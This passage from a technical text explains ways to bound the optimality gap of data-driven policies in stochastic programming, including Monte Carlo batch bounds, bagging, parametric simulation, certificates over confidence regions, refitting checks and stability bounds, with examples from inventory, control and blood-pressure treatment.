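Estimating the policy's value on held-out data does not give the best achievable value. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, use the optimizer's curse to bound it. When the aim is to minimise expected cost, the lowest average cost that any decision achieves on a batch of n samples is no higher than the truly best decision's average cost on that batch. The truly best decision's batch average equals the true optimal cost in expectation, so the expected minimum is at or below the true optimum, and it gets closer as n grows.

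To check a fixed candidate policy, an analyst

1. draws about 30 independent batches of n samples;
2. finds the lowest achievable average cost on each batch and subtracts it from the candidate's average cost on the same batch;
3. averages the 30 differences and adds a margin of about 1.7 standard errors.

The result is an approximate 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the gap. Using the same samples for both costs prevents negative differences and usually makes the differences less variable.

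The bound requires independent samples, costs with finite variance, exact optimisation on each batch and a candidate policy chosen without using those batches, but it doesn't require a parametric model. For the shop that fits an exponential model to uniform demand, batches of 100 days of real demand would give an estimated gap of about 46 per cent of the optimal cost, close to the true 45 per cent.

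When the true gap is small, the bound can be much too large. If the cost is (a − W)² and W has variance 1, the lowest achievable expected cost is 1, but the minimum on a batch of n samples averages 1 − 1/n, so the estimated gap is too high by 1/n on average. A decision based on 100 samples has an average gap of 0.01, but the estimate from batches of 100 would average 0.02 before the margin is added. Confirming such a small gap requires batches much larger than the calibration set.

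Bayraksan and Morton (2005), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, showed that one or two batches can be enough. Their method calculates the standard error from the differences between individual samples within a batch. In a newsvendor problem where the candidate earned 10 per cent less than the optimum, their 90 per cent intervals contained the true gap this often:

| Batches | Total samples | Share of intervals containing the gap |
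|---|---|---|
| 30 batches of 50 | 1,500 | 98.7% |
| 1 batch of 50 | 50 | 87.6% |
| 2 batches of 25 | 50 | 92.7% |

An estimated gap of exactly zero is a warning sign. It appears when the candidate is the best decision for the batch, which can happen by chance if two decisions are nearly tied. In one of Bayraksan and Morton's examples, the candidate is the worst possible decision, with a gap of 0.2. With one batch of 50 samples, it has a 24 per cent chance of looking optimal, in which case the interval has zero width. A second batch of 50 lowers this chance to 6 per cent. In a power-generation problem, the optimal plan and one inferior plan each came out best in about 45 per cent of batches of 500. Intervals for the inferior plan contained its true gap far less often than the intended 90 per cent.

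Mak and colleagues assumed a computer could generate as many samples as needed, but an analyst with limited real records has to choose between a few large batches, which widen the margin, and many small ones, which make the estimated optimum too optimistic. Lam and Qian (2018), in *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging*, ease this trade-off by drawing many overlapping subsamples of size k from the same n records and averaging their minimum costs. The standard error then shrinks like 1/√n, instead of depending on the number of separate batches. In general k has to grow more slowly than √n, but it can be almost proportional to n if costs satisfy a Lipschitz condition in the decision.

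Solving thousands of optimisation problems can be slow. *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging* (RoyChowdhury and Lam, 2026) reduces the work by repeating the whole averaging procedure on only a few resampled data sets and using a t-distribution to account for having so few. Its guarantee covers smaller subsamples, whose size k grows more slowly than n^(1/4), and these make the bound on the optimal cost more optimistic.

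*Assessing Policy Quality in Multi-stage Stochastic Programming* (Chiralaksanakul and Morton, 2003) applies this kind of bound to policies that act over several stages. When decisions depend on observed features, the analyst has to restrict the permitted rules, as with sample average approximation, so the bound covers only the gap between the chosen policy and the best permitted rule.

### Simulating from the fitted model

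If the analyst trusts the parametric model, they can simulate the whole procedure. They take θ̂ as the true parameter value, draw an artificial data set of size n, re-estimate the parameters and compute a new plug-in policy. The gap of this new policy is easy to calculate because the best policy for θ̂ is known. Repeating this a thousand times gives an average gap and a 95th percentile. These figures describe policies computed from data sets of this size, so they don't show whether the actual data set led to an unusually small gap.

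For the shop with exponential demand, the simulation is exact apart from random simulation error. The gap as a share of the optimal cost has the same distribution for every θ, so using θ̂ instead of θ* makes no difference. With 100 days of records, the simulated and true averages are both 1.15 per cent.

The method is less reliable when options are nearly tied. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.50 and 0.55 and 100 trials of each option, the true average gap is 0.012. If the estimated difference is 0.15, the simulated gap is only 0.003, because a difference that large is easy to detect. If the estimated difference is 0.01, the simulated gap is 0.004, because choosing the wrong option then seems to lose little. Averaged over all possible data sets, the simulated gap is about 0.008, a third too low. More data do not remove this problem in the worst case.

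A wrong model causes a much larger error, because the artificial data always come from the model. If demand is really uniform, the simulation still gives a loss of 1.15 per cent, while the shop loses about 45 per cent. Comparing the artificial data with the real records can show that the model is wrong. Under the exponential model, demand should exceed twice its mean on about 14 days in 100, but records of uniform demand would contain hardly any such days.

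### A certificate for every plausible parameter

Unlike a simulation at θ̂, a certificate covers a whole confidence region, which is the set of parameter values consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level. The analyst finds the largest gap the chosen policy would have at any θ in the region. If the region contains θ* with 95 per cent probability, the policy's true gap is at most this large with at least that probability.

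Suppose an engineer estimates a = 1 in the control system x' = ax + u + noise from the earlier section, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.1. Over this interval, the largest gap between the chosen policy's cost and the optimal cost is 0.026, about 1.5 per cent of the optimal cost, and it occurs at a = 1.1. None of the general theorems in that section gives a guarantee when the error in a is this large.

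To prove this bound for every value of a, the engineer divides the interval into cells. Checking only a finite list of values could miss a larger gap at a value in between. For each cell, the engineer subtracts the lowest optimal cost from the highest cost that the controller could have. Treating the whole interval as one cell gives a bound of 0.32, because the two costs come from opposite ends. Twenty equal cells reduce it to 0.043, and two hundred to 0.028.

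An infinite bound is a useful warning that the plug-in controller may not stabilise the true system. If the estimate were 1.5 and the interval ran from 0.9 to 2.1, the bound would be infinite because the region would include systems that the controller fails to stabilise.

Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, developed a cell method for Markov decision processes. They certify menus of actions, so that a doctor can choose any recommended treatment at each visit and still stay within a loss limit. A single policy is a menu with one action in each state. Their method

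1. bounds the rewards and transition probabilities in each cell;
2. bounds the loss from each permitted action now, and adds the largest possible losses from later choices;
3. splits any cell whose bound exceeds the limit, and repeats.

The search can certify a menu, prove that no policy meets the limit, or end unresolved with upper and lower bounds on the smallest achievable loss.

Comparing two actions under the same parameter values tightens the bound, because shared terms cancel. In one of Song and Marrero's examples, this reduced the bound from 0.21 to 0.01, which was the true loss. If every reward and probability can instead vary independently within its own interval, finding a violation of the limit is NP-hard. Checking only the corners of the region can miss the largest loss. In a three-state example, the loss was 1.63 at an interior point but at most 1.43 at the corners.

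Song and Marrero tested the method on blood-pressure treatment, using uncertain forecasts of patients' blood pressure and cholesterol. Their sample represents about 32 million American adults with more than one suitable treatment. For 93.6 per cent of them, the method certified a set of treatments that would lose the patient at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health. When the method ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, its sets met that limit for only 0.2 per cent.

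A certificate's bound may not hold if the true parameter lies outside the certificate's region or if the model is wrong. The bound can also be pessimistic, because it depends on the worst parameter value in the region, however unlikely that value is.

### Refitting on half the data

A simpler check is to compute the policy again from half the calibration samples and compare the two policies on held-out data. If the gap is A/n, halving the data doubles it, so the difference in performance is an estimate of the original gap. If the gap is B/√n, halving the data increases it by only 41 per cent, so the original gap is about 2.4 times the difference.

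The analyst cannot tell from a single comparison which rate applies, so they also refit on a quarter of the data. If the fast rate applies, going from half the data to a quarter should add about twice as much loss as going from all the data to half, compared with about 1.4 times as much if the slow rate applies.

These differences are small compared with the noise. For the shop with 100 days of records and exponential demand with a mean of 100, halving the data raises the expected cost by about 2.6 a day. Measuring this increase with a standard error of 1 from one random half would take roughly 4,800 held-out days. Averaging over many random halves reduces that to about 140 days, because some halves give orders that are too high and others too low, so most of the noise cancels.

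A large difference between the policies computed from all, half and a quarter of the data means that more data would help. The policy may still be bad when the difference is small, because all three policies can share a permanent loss from a wrong model, which the check cannot detect.

### Is a new policy worth adopting?

Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis estimate how much the best policy in a class would improve on a baseline. If the baseline is a policy that someone has already chosen, this improvement is that policy's suboptimality gap relative to the class. If the upper confidence limit on the improvement is below the cost of introducing a new policy, there is little reason to develop one.

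Learning and evaluating a policy on the same data gives valid confidence intervals in large samples if the best policy is unique, but standard intervals can fail if several policies are equally good. This happens, for example, when some patients respond to neither treatment. Whitehouse and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a policy to the data collected so far, evaluating it on the next sample, and repeating. This method uses nearly every record both to choose and to evaluate policies, but never evaluates a policy on the data used to choose it. They applied it to an experiment with job-assistance programmes in Jordan. Their estimates were generally more cautious than those in the original analysis, but they still confirmed that tailoring the programmes improved employment among Syrian refugees.

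An organisation may also need evidence that its chosen policy is better than the current one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes choosing a policy partly by how clearly a later evaluation could show that it is better. This can mean accepting a policy with a lower expected value.

### Variation between calibration sets

Even a procedure with a small average gap can produce a bad policy from an unlucky data set. In the example with 100 trials of each option, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.021, nearly twice its average.

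Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026), in *Stable Policy Learning*, relate this variation to how strongly the policy depends on any one record. Let β be the most that replacing one record can change the true value of the learned policy. They prove that the probability of a gap at least t above its average is at most

exp(−2t²/(nβ²)).

In the two-option example, one record can reverse the plug-in policy's choice for everyone, so β equals the full difference of 0.05 and the bound is almost useless.

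Barnhard and colleagues propose learning a decision from each of many subsamples of size m, then treating people with a probability equal to the share of subsamples that favour treatment. Each record then affects only a fraction m/n of the decisions, so β is at most m/n times the average size of the treatment effect. Averaging the decisions gives the same expected value as using one random subsample of size m, with less variation.

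Small subsamples also make each vote less accurate. Suppose the true difference is 0.05 and there are 10,000 records, half for each option. With subsamples of 50, the bound limits the chance of a gap at least 0.03 above average to about 6 per cent. But about 36 per cent of the votes favour the worse option, so the average gap is 0.018. The plug-in policy based on all the records has practically no gap. In Barnhard and colleagues' theory, smaller subsamples likewise bring no benefit when the squared estimation error falls like 1/m, as it does in ordinary parametric models. Subsampling can help in small experiments where accuracy improves more slowly and the decision-maker particularly wants to avoid a bad draw.
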